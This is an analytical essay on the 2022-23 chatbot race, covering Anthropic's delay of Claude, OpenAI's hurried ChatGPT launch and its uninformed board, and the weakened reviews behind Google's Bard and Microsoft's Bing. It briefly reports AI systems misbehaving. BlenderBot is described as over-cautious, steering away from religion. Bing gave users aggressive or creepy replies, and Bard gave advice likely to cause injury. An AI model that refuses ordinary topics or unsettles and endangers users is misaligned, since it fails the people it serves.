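The cost also has to be one the sender expected. If Anthropic's founders shared even some of Google's doubt that a chatbot would be popular, they expected to give up much less than they did, and the billions that Anthropic may have lost reflect bad luck as well as principle.

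### What the delay committed Anthropic to

CSET's general definition of a costly signal is a statement or action that will hurt the sender if it backs down. The Claude delay instead hurt Anthropic for as long as it held back, and Anthropic could end that harm at any time by releasing Claude. It had made no public promise to wait, so a release in October 2022 would have broken no commitment and would probably have been seen as a triumph.

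Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why this difference matters. They ask whether the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, a far graver matter than a chatbot launch. They distinguish sacrifices that only convey information about a country's intentions from those that change its later incentives. It is hard to tell a restrained country from an aggressive one by the first kind of sacrifice, because an aggressive country may also accept it and wait until it is strong enough to strike. A commitment that penalizes aggression itself is more promising but much harder to arrange.

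The Claude delay was an informative signal at best. It created no penalty for a later release, apart from the embarrassment of appearing less careful than people had supposed. Patell and Guest describe two further weaknesses of such signals, and Anthropic's history has examples of both. Intentions can change, either because new people take charge or because the same people change their minds. The plan that Branwen heard about in October 2022 was gone by the time of Claude 3, although Amodei was still running the company. The sender's position can also change. How a country behaves when it is weak may reveal little about what it will do when it is strong. Anthropic grew from about fifty employees in 2022 to around 500 in 2024, and raised more than $7 billion from investors that included Amazon and Google.

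Anthropic also kept training models during the delay. This left most of the danger in place for anyone who feared the technology itself and not just a rush of products. Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from them too. The argument is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted the best model could also make it, so rivals could not tell from the delay whether Anthropic would slow down its research.

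### Who could see it?

The signal came late for policymakers, the intended readers of the CSET brief, but from March 2023 they could read that Anthropic had withheld a working chatbot and compare this with what other companies had done. A sacrifice disclosed afterwards can still reveal something about the people who made it. Companies prefer to disclose decisions that make them look good, but there is at least some outside confirmation that the chatbot existed before ChatGPT.

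The delay was a poor signal to OpenAI and Google, the companies whose behaviour Anthropic hoped to influence. Anthropic does not mention in any of its accounts that it told either company in 2022 that it was holding Claude back, or asked them to do the same. A public announcement could have set off the race that Amodei feared, by revealing that a small start-up had built such a capable chatbot. A private message would have carried less of that risk, but Anthropic would have had to trust people whom several of its founders had recently left.

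Without such a message, rivals who learned that Claude existed could not easily tell whether Anthropic meant to withhold it or was about to launch it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that when rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, Altman told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible.

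## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT in November 2022?

The story of Altman's order comes from a June 2026 Reuters article about the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which Daily Sabah and Inside Retail both carried. Reuters relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" in 2022, while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside its next language model, GPT-4. One of the four recalled the reaction to the rumours about Anthropic as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

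If the Reuters story is true, the rumour of Claude helped bring about the launch that started the race Anthropic says it was trying to avoid. But OpenAI staff who spoke under their own names in the months after the launch gave quite different reasons.

### The chatbot OpenAI nearly shelved

OpenAI began building ChatGPT in early 2022 to improve its language models, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and one team thought conversation would be a good way to correct this because people's replies would constantly show where the model had gone wrong. Test users were lukewarm because they didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked suitable training data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the company finally released the general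 chatbot almost as a last resort, and that he had been one of the people who doubted it would work.

A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Willison (2025), gives a similar account with more precise dates. Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on the specialised versions. They changed their minds in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI products. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

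Many OpenAI employees expected little from the launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, as Tech Policy Press noted. One employee told them about a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the passage Willison quotes, but one million people had used it after five days.

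The bets are better evidence than the executives' later statements, because staff placed them before anyone knew the result. A start-up with a sudden success has some reason to exaggerate its surprise. Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the excitement, and The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the company had worried about launching a dud. Schulman, more hopeful than most, expected ChatGPT to gain a following but did not foresee how popular it would become.

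### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. Users could flag bad replies, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. The company was especially interested in harmful replies that might come up in ordinary use, which a company's own testers may miss because they spend much of their time trying to provoke bad replies.

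Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave a similar account in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history published by MIT Technology Review in March 2023. She said staff had seen ChatGPT as a "research preview", meant partly to fix some of the technology's flaws with the public's help. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said they had not wanted to oversell it.

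OpenAI also called the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing AI systems in stages and learning from each release. It had already done this with GPT-3 and with Codex, a model that writes computer code. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the launch, wrote in a 2024 Economist article quoted by Business Insider that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available for more than eight months by November 2022. ChatGPT added further training in conversation and a free website where anyone could use it. The launch extended OpenAI's existing practice, whereas Google or Anthropic would have had to depart from theirs to launch a chatbot on this scale.

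The research motive is believable. A chatbot that learns from conversation needs people to talk to it, and its developers learn little from a small group of testers who can't think of anything to say. But the same motive would also have justified a larger closed test, and it gave OpenAI no reason to hurry.

Kahn suggested that money was another possible motive. OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors when ChatGPT came out, though it told him the timing was coincidental. It needed the money, since documents Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and expenses of about $545 million, mostly for computing and data. A popular chatbot would help persuade investors, but this explains why OpenAI was glad of ChatGPT's success better than it explains the launch, because if the executives shared their employees' low expectations, they can't have been relying on ChatGPT to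 impress anyone.

### How good is the evidence for the rumour?

The Reuters account is fairly specific about the date and what Altman asked for. The "we" in the remark about shipping in two weeks suggests that at least one of the four people was working at OpenAI at the time. But the four were recalling events from three and a half years earlier, and Reuters published their memories in an article about the two companies' intense rivalry, while both were preparing to go public. Schulman did not respond to Reuters, and the companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

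Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published on the third anniversary of the launch and about six months before the Reuters article, offers some support. According to an extract in it, some employees were nervous that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman went ahead, "hoping to beat a competitor to market" and to see how ordinary people might use the technology. The two articles may draw on some of the same people, so they should count as less than two independent reports. The extract also gives both motives, which seems more realistic than an account in which Altman cared only about research or only about Anthropic.

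The Forbes account also supports the rumour explanation, although the passage Willison quotes does not mention Anthropic. It places the change of mind in November, the month when Reuters' sources say the rumour arrived. Brockman said the specialised chatbots had failed, which explains why OpenAI returned to the general one but not why the work had to be finished in two weeks. Feedback from the public would have been just as useful in January. Something else probably made OpenAI hurry, and the rumour is the only available explanation that fits the date so closely. The rumour more likely than not affected the timing, but nobody has published a message or memo from November 2022 that would confirm it.

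Altman may have expected more from ChatGPT than his staff did, which would help explain why OpenAI rushed to beat Anthropic with a product they expected to flop. OpenAI also had little to lose, because it had already built the chatbot and its underlying model, and people would soon have forgotten a free research preview that failed. Waiting could have been worse if Anthropic had launched a successful chatbot first. There was also some ill feeling, since Reuters reported that many OpenAI employees saw the departure of Anthropic's founders as a rebuke to Altman.

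It is much less certain whether anyone at OpenAI knew how good Claude was. Reuters reported only that OpenAI had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Writers on internet forums have guessed that an OpenAI employee saw or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude, and that this led to much of the work on ChatGPT. One of them put the chance of this at only about 30%. A leak would not be surprising, because Anthropic had let friends and selected researchers use Claude. But OpenAI had started on its chatbot in early 2022, using methods it had developed for an earlier model and a base model that finished training at about that time. A demonstration of Claude might have changed OpenAI's mind about releasing ChatGPT, but it is unlikely to have inspired much of the work.

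OpenAI could feel threatened without knowing Claude's abilities, since it had its own chatbot and could guess what a similar one would be like. Knowing that Anthropic was deliberately holding Claude back would have been more useful. Reuters' sources described a rumour about Anthropic's project but said nothing about its plans for release. An OpenAI executive who heard that a rival had been building a chatbot would naturally assume the rival meant to launch it.

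### Did the rumour change the decision or only the date?

If OpenAI already planned to release an assistant in March 2023, the rumour brought its first public chatbot forward by just three or four months. But Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI officials had considered a March launch "at one point", not that they had planned one. According to Forbes, the company had shelved its chatbot that autumn. If it had also given up the idea of a March launch, the chatbot might have stayed unreleased for much longer without the rumour.

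The two accounts are consistent if they concern the two different projects Reuters described. OpenAI could have shelved the simple chat interface, which its testers didn't much like, while it kept working on a more ambitious assistant for GPT-4. The rumour would then have led it to return to the chat interface because that was the one it could finish in time. Nobody involved has confirmed this, and the projects may have overlapped more than the word "separately" implies.

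On this reading, the rumour led OpenAI to release a free preview running on GPT-3.5, when the public might otherwise have first seen a more finished assistant running on GPT-4. A later launch would have given Google and Anthropic a few more months before they had to respond, but they would have faced a stronger product.

OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot in 2023 even without the rumour. It had already offered the public GPT-3, Codex and its image generator DALL-E 2, and it believed in learning from public use. The possible March launch fits this pattern. It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's enthusiasm for releases depended on what other companies were doing, because all the accounts we have of the November decision come from a year in which competitors were launching products. Forbes mentioned the boom around Stable Diffusion as one reason for the change of mind, and that boom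 would have put some pressure on OpenAI even if Anthropic had never built Claude.

### What safety work had OpenAI done?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give replies that people prefer. OpenAI described the stages of this method in its announcement.

1. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them.
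2. Trainers then compared several possible replies to the same message and ranked them from best to worst.
3. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies as the trainers would.
4. It trained the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the process several times.

The method makes a chatbot more helpful and can also make it safer, because trainers can rank a harmful reply below a polite refusal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained in much the same way, replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit.

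OpenAI also ran a separate filter that blocked some kinds of unsafe content or warned users about them. It expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content. It admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, show bias, or write convincing nonsense. It said the nonsense was hard to fix, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against, and partly because a more cautious model would refuse questions it could answer correctly.

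Google had found much the same faults in LaMDA and had published the model's scores for safety and groundedness. OpenAI said its training had brought "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful replies, but its announcement contained no figures. Readers at the time therefore couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was safer than the chatbot Google was withholding or whether OpenAI was willing to accept more mistakes.

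It is also unclear how carefully OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT before the launch. Hao and Warzel reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. At least one safety researcher did contribute, since the announcement thanks Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems under human control, among the people who worked on ChatGPT. Toner, a former OpenAI director, later testified that the methods of the company's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*), which suggests that they were less careful at the start.

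Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the internal safety board, when only one had. Courthouse News, which reported the testimony, did not say when this happened or which variants she meant. The testimony bears on how much the directors could trust what Altman told them about safety, but it may concern later versions, so it is not evidence that the original ChatGPT skipped a review.

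OpenAI released ChatGPT while holding back a stronger model. VentureBeat was already writing about rumours of GPT-4 on the day of the launch, and by January 2023 Kahn had reported that OpenAI was testing it and that it was more powerful than its predecessor. According to Branwen, Anthropic planned to do much the same with its own best models.

### What the board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its job was to make sure the company served its mission of benefiting humanity. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known about the release in advance and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," the South China Morning Post reported.

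Toner repeated this in a recorded deposition played to a jury in Oakland in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of turning the company into a moneymaking business behind his back. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) presented her evidence as part of a wider pattern of secrecy. Toner said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee him.

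Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without anyone telling the board. Altman and Brockman were directors themselves, so "the entire board" must mean the members from outside the company. If those members learned of the launch from Twitter, they can only have complained afterwards, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* described this as concern about releasing ChatGPT, which might suggest that they had objected beforehand.

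Both women had reasons to be critical. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and lost her seat when he returned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner told her story two years before the trial, and Zilis had sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal, so neither seems to have invented the complaint to help Musk in court. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the launch.

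OpenAI's replies haven't contradicted the two former directors on the main point. Taylor, who became chairman after the board that dismissed Altman left, said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. In their Economist article, he and Summers argued that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an existing model, in effect saying that the launch had not seemed important enough to bring to the board. This fits with the betting pool and with the instruction to staff, mentioned in the Briefly extract, not to call ChatGPT a product launch. The two-week deadline reported by Reuters would also have left little time to consult anyone.

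Even a small launch would have been worth mentioning to the board if its purpose was to get ahead of a rival. OpenAI's mission gave its directors a reason to care about races between developers, and Toner cared enough to co-write the CSET brief that praised Anthropic for waiting. She might have asked Altman to wait too, or at least to find out what Anthropic intended. Because Altman didn't tell the board, the outside directors, whose job was to put the mission first, had no say in the choice. Any payoffs we assign to OpenAI for November 2022 therefore have to describe what Altman and his executives wanted.

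## What did Google, Anthropic and their rivals do after ChatGPT?

Google's executives at first defended their existing policy. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, Manyika was still speaking publicly about the dangers of AI (Robison, 2022). Pichai and Dean gave staff their reasons for caution that same week. After CNBC published their remarks on 13 December, Gizmodo reported in *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* that Google did not plan to hurry.

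By then Pichai had probably decided otherwise. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, called in four of his staff on a Friday before Christmas and told them to redo their slides for a product safety meeting. Pichai wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. If the Times was counting from ChatGPT's launch, the ninth day was Friday 9 December, the end of the week in which Pichai and Dean had told employees why Google was being careful.

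Pichai may have been sincere. He also told the staff meeting that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for conversational AI and that Google could "ship new stuff", according to Newsio. But the executives' reported remarks in mid-December were a very poor guide to what Google was about to do.

### The code red

The public learned of the change on 21 December, when the Times reported the code red. An executive told the paper that responding to chatbots was make or break for Google, as Hemmadi noted. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported that Google had moved people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products before a conference in May. Executives discussed selling LaMDA to other businesses as a cloud service. They also considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning those users that the technology could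 produce false or offensive statements.

SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) adds that these early prototypes might have to meet lower trust and safety standards. In *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, Li thought it unclear whether Google even meant to announce products by May. These articles all summarise the same Times report, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable. The Times did have internal memos and a recording, though, and in late January CNBC reported on another memo, which asked one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023). Google would not confirm that a public chatbot was on the way.

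Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and had left their daily roles in 2019, also came back to help. A January 2023 Times article, carried by Deccan Herald, reported that they held several meetings with executives in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation. They reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into the search engine. Their return shows that Pichai thought the matter was urgent, but he appears to have changed course before asking for their help.

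The same article described a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The list included an image generator, a tool for trying on clothes, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, an app for viewing shoes in 3D and several aids for programmers. Google had probably gathered projects that were already under way and given them earlier dates or more staff, since it could hardly have invented them all in the few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The slides also included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, planned for May, which suggests that in December Google still expected to show some of its work through its small, controlled app.

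### Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, describing it as an experimental service based on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft was due to present its new Bing the next day. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals* that it was "about time" Google made a move, although only "trusted testers" could use Bard at first.

Judging by the date, Google seems to have moved earlier than planned so that Microsoft would not move first. Google then gave the press another look at Bard at an event in Paris on 8 February. It had originally scheduled that event to discuss regional search features, Fox Business reported. But Google brought forward only the publicity that week. The public could not use Bard for another six weeks, so Microsoft still offered ordinary users a search chatbot before Google did.

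In Google's promotional video, Bard gave a wrong answer to a question about which satellite had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake, and Google's parent company lost nearly $100 billion in market value as its shares fell by 9%, according to Fortune (2023). Dean had warned staff two months earlier that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up, and the episode seemed to prove him right. But investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's presentation the day before, so the mistake may not explain the whole loss.

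Pichai wrote to employees that month that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned people's trust over time. Google then tested Bard with a much larger group, including about 80,000 of its own staff. It opened the chatbot to some members of the public on 21 March. That day, Pichai warned employees in a memo quoted by Fortune (2023) that "things will go wrong".

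It is unclear whether Bard was a reaction to ChatGPT or an existing plan. Google already had the model, and Reid's team had been demonstrating search products with generated answers since early 2022. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had thought LaMDA sentient, told The Washington Post that Google planned to release LaMDA fully to the public at the end of 2022. The Post's story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), gives no other source for this plan. Google had dismissed Lemoine that summer, so he probably knew little about its intentions in the autumn.

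The evidence that Google reacted to ChatGPT is much stronger. Google moved staff between departments, asked a team in writing for a response to ChatGPT, and told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard because of the excitement about chatbots. Google would probably have launched a conversational product eventually, but OpenAI considerably influenced Bard's timing and its form as a general chatbot.

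### Microsoft's new Bing

On 7 February, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. This is the launch that people most often mistake for a response to ChatGPT. Around that time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. He was boasting, but the remark suggests that he wanted Google to respond.

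Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, had been preparing for months before ChatGPT appeared. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a Times article from April 2023, reports that ethics specialists and other employees at Microsoft wrote documents about the dangers of a planned chatbot ten months before Bard's launch, or around May 2022. That summer, Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model, asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu written in English letters. He decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

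ChatGPT may still have affected the date of the Bing launch. The Bing team was hurrying by December, and the success of a chatbot from Microsoft's own partner gave it good reason to. Mollman (2023) wrote that the speed of the launch caught Google off guard. Google can't have been surprised that the product existed, because the press had reported in January that Microsoft was working on it.

If Microsoft would have launched a chatbot in Bing even without ChatGPT's public release, then Google would still have faced a competing chatbot some time in 2023. Microsoft was a distant second in search and had a strong incentive to challenge Google. Accounts that go straight from ChatGPT to Bard leave this out, and so make OpenAI's decision look more decisive than it was.

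### Claude, Ernie Bot and LLaMA

Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude before ChatGPT launched, and said it no longer had a reason to wait because of other companies' progress. So only the timing of Claude's launch could have been a reaction to ChatGPT.

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and at first limited access to people it invited. It had been developing language models under the Ernie name since 2019 but announced the chatbot only in February, when ChatGPT was already famous. Like Google, Baidu seems to have turned existing research into a public product sooner because of OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told the Post that people had thought China would push American companies, "but looks like it’s start-ups".

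Meta was already willing to release chatbots and similar tools before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It launched BlenderBot in August 2022 and kept the chatbot online after it made racist comments. In November it released Galactica, a model that summarised scientific research, and withdrew it three days later after critics complained of inaccurate and biased summaries. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could apply to use. It is hard to call this a reaction to ChatGPT, because LLaMA wasn't a chatbot for the public and Meta had shared an earlier language model with researchers in May 2022. Within about a week somebody had leaked the models online, and Meta lost control over who could use them.

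ChatGPT seems to have changed Meta's attitude to caution more than it changed Meta's timetable. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". He said Meta had been "overly careful about content moderation", for instance by having the chatbot change the subject when someone asked about religion. One employee told the Post that colleagues were circulating memos urging Meta to approve AI projects faster. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always wanted efficient reviews but that its priority was to make the right decisions.

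The launches therefore had quite different origins, although they came within about seven weeks of one another. Capelouto (2023), in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, says that ChatGPT led to an "arms race" among the technology giants. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, says more cautiously that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". This second description fits Google and Baidu well, Anthropic fairly well, and Microsoft and Meta less well.

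### What happened to Google's safety reviews

Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director, called the competition "a race to the bottom". People who use this phrase usually mean that companies launched products earlier and checked them less carefully, and that this put the public in more danger. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A company can launch earlier by cutting paperwork that never protected anyone. It can also weaken a check without harming the public, for example if its users would otherwise have turned to a worse product.

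The best evidence of weaker checks comes from two investigations published in April 2023. The Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg, in an article carried by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), spoke to 18 current and former Google workers. Both also saw internal documents. Some people may have spoken to both, and workers who were happy with the reviews had less reason to talk to a reporter, but a named Google manager confirmed part of what the sources said.

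That manager was Jen Gennai, who led the group that checked Google's products against its AI principles. In a recording that the Times heard, she described Walker's meeting with the Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel of executives who discussed the safety of new products. She recalled Walker telling them that AI was the company's priority and asking, "What are your concerns? Let’s get in line." He asked them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

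Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. At a December meeting with her own group, Gennai said that a product might not need to reach 99% for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Child safety still required 100%. Her remarks are the clearest sign that Google lowered a standard, but they concern only fairness. Nobody has published Bard's scores, so we don't know whether it would have failed the old standard and passed the new one.

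The slides the Times saw in January show a similar division. For the search engine with chatbot features, Google's priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and remove misinformation. For other products its standard was lower, and it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output without necessarily preventing it. The main risks Google listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust, all of which could lead to lawsuits against the company. Lawyers may well have prepared that list for other lawyers, so it doesn't prove that Google had stopped caring about its users.

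Employees who tried Bard before its launch were often appalled. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

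### The disputed risk evaluation

In March two members of Gennai's group evaluated Bard and recommended that Google block the launch. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the list. She then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

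These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. By giving a reason to leave their recommendation out of the document, she effectively confirmed that she had removed it. It is harder to judge whether she also made the risks sound milder without seeing both versions. If the senior leaders received only her version, they may have approved the launch without knowing that the people who had examined Bard most closely wanted to stop it.

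Her explanation also shows how useful the word "experiment" was to Google. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided after ChatGPT that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Calling it that also limited what Google's own reviewers could recommend. But Google was also planning to put this technology into its search engine, so the experiment was the first stage of a very large launch. That weakened the case for a lighter review, which might be reasonable for a real experiment because fewer people will see the results and the company can stop at any time.

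Google's ethics staff told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to get in the way of its new AI tools or try to kill them. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. But the responsible AI team had lost at least three people in January, including its head of governance and programmes, when Google's parent company cut about 12,000 jobs.

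### Were the reviews strong before?

Google's reviews had never been as strict as its public statements implied, so comparisons with 2022 need some care. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except those for cloud computing deals and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness as a distraction from "real work". Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google dated from 2020, told the Post that people who warned about harm had never had much power and were lucky to be invited to a meeting.

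Google was already resisting criticism before ChatGPT. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing from mathematical theorems that the largest models carry unusual security and privacy risks. He published it through his university instead and resigned in early 2023, citing "research censorship" as one of his reasons.

Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the public and gave safety as a reason. Before December 2022, people who objected to a launch were usually asking for what cautious executives already wanted. Afterwards they were asking executives to give up one of Pichai's priorities, and they lost. The reviewers' formal powers may have changed very little, since the executives' own reluctance had largely protected the public before.

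Google kept up its new speed after the launch. The Information reported later in 2023 that lawyers could start and finish a review of a new Bard feature in a day, and that the team could prepare in a week what might once have taken a quarter. The pace startled some staff and invigorated others. A one-day review can still be sound, especially when several hundred people are working on the product and the feature is small. Another former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers had such trouble getting access to Google's best models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Making access easier sped up the work without removing any obvious protection.

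### Microsoft's ethics staff

The evidence about Microsoft is more mixed, and much of it dates from before ChatGPT. Five current and former employees told the Times that the company did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI guidelines. Ethics specialists working on the chatbot couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems, although openness was one of Microsoft's stated principles. Some of them argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up.

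Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, disagreed. She said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people had access to the training data, and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. Both accounts of the training data could be true if Microsoft gave only some specialists access to it.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings. After the launch they recorded further worries, including that users might depend too much on the chatbot or think it was human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, though Crampton said hundreds of other employees were still working on ethics.

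The most quoted evidence is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent in March 2023 and the Times saw. He wrote that worrying just then about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. The email shows how at least one senior person at Microsoft thought about competition, but it can't explain how Microsoft had reviewed the new Bing, which had already launched. Microsoft seems to have put speed ahead of some of its specialists' concerns because it saw a chance to challenge Google, and it had begun doing so before anyone outside OpenAI knew what ChatGPT would become.

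### The testing that companies still did

Companies kept testing their products during the rush. Google let its own staff and selected outsiders use Bard for about six weeks before opening it to some of the public, and it said it had kept the launch limited because of the internal debates. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google's checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Microsoft also limited its first release, and both companies built filters to block hate speech and obviously harmful content. Google lost some publicity by moving more slowly after the Bing announcement, which suggests that speed was not its only concern.

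GPT-4 is probably the best example of a developer taking its time. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent about six months of that time making the model safer and had more than fifty outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. ChatGPT's success gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to launch GPT-4 early, but it doesn't appear to have done so. On the day of the release, however, Microsoft revealed that the new Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4, so some of the public had already been using the model for five weeks.

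The companies also made safety commitments later in 2023. In July, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to internal and external testing of new models before release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. In December, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would assess dangerous capabilities. None of the companies had promised as much in public before ChatGPT, which is evidence against a simple decline in standards.

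The White House commitments are weak evidence about early 2023, though. They were voluntary, and those on testing applied only to future models more powerful than the ones already available, so they wouldn't have covered Bard. They may also have been partly a result of the rush, which weakened companies' internal checks and alarmed people who could push for outside ones. In the weeks after Bard's launch, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, more than a thousand researchers and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and President Biden said that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. By May Google was telling the public that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered more than competition, according to PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not a Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades*.

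### Was the public in more danger?

There is much less evidence for this claim than for the other two. The products did have faults. MIT Technology Review (2023) reported that users found within days that the new Bing gave wrong or nonsensical answers, including conspiracy theories. Some also had disturbing conversations with it, and Microsoft limited the length of chats to make aggressive or creepy replies less likely. But a bad answer harms someone only if they believe it or act on it. The employees who complained about Bard's scuba advice described what could happen to a diver who followed it, and neither the Times nor Bloomberg reported that anyone had.

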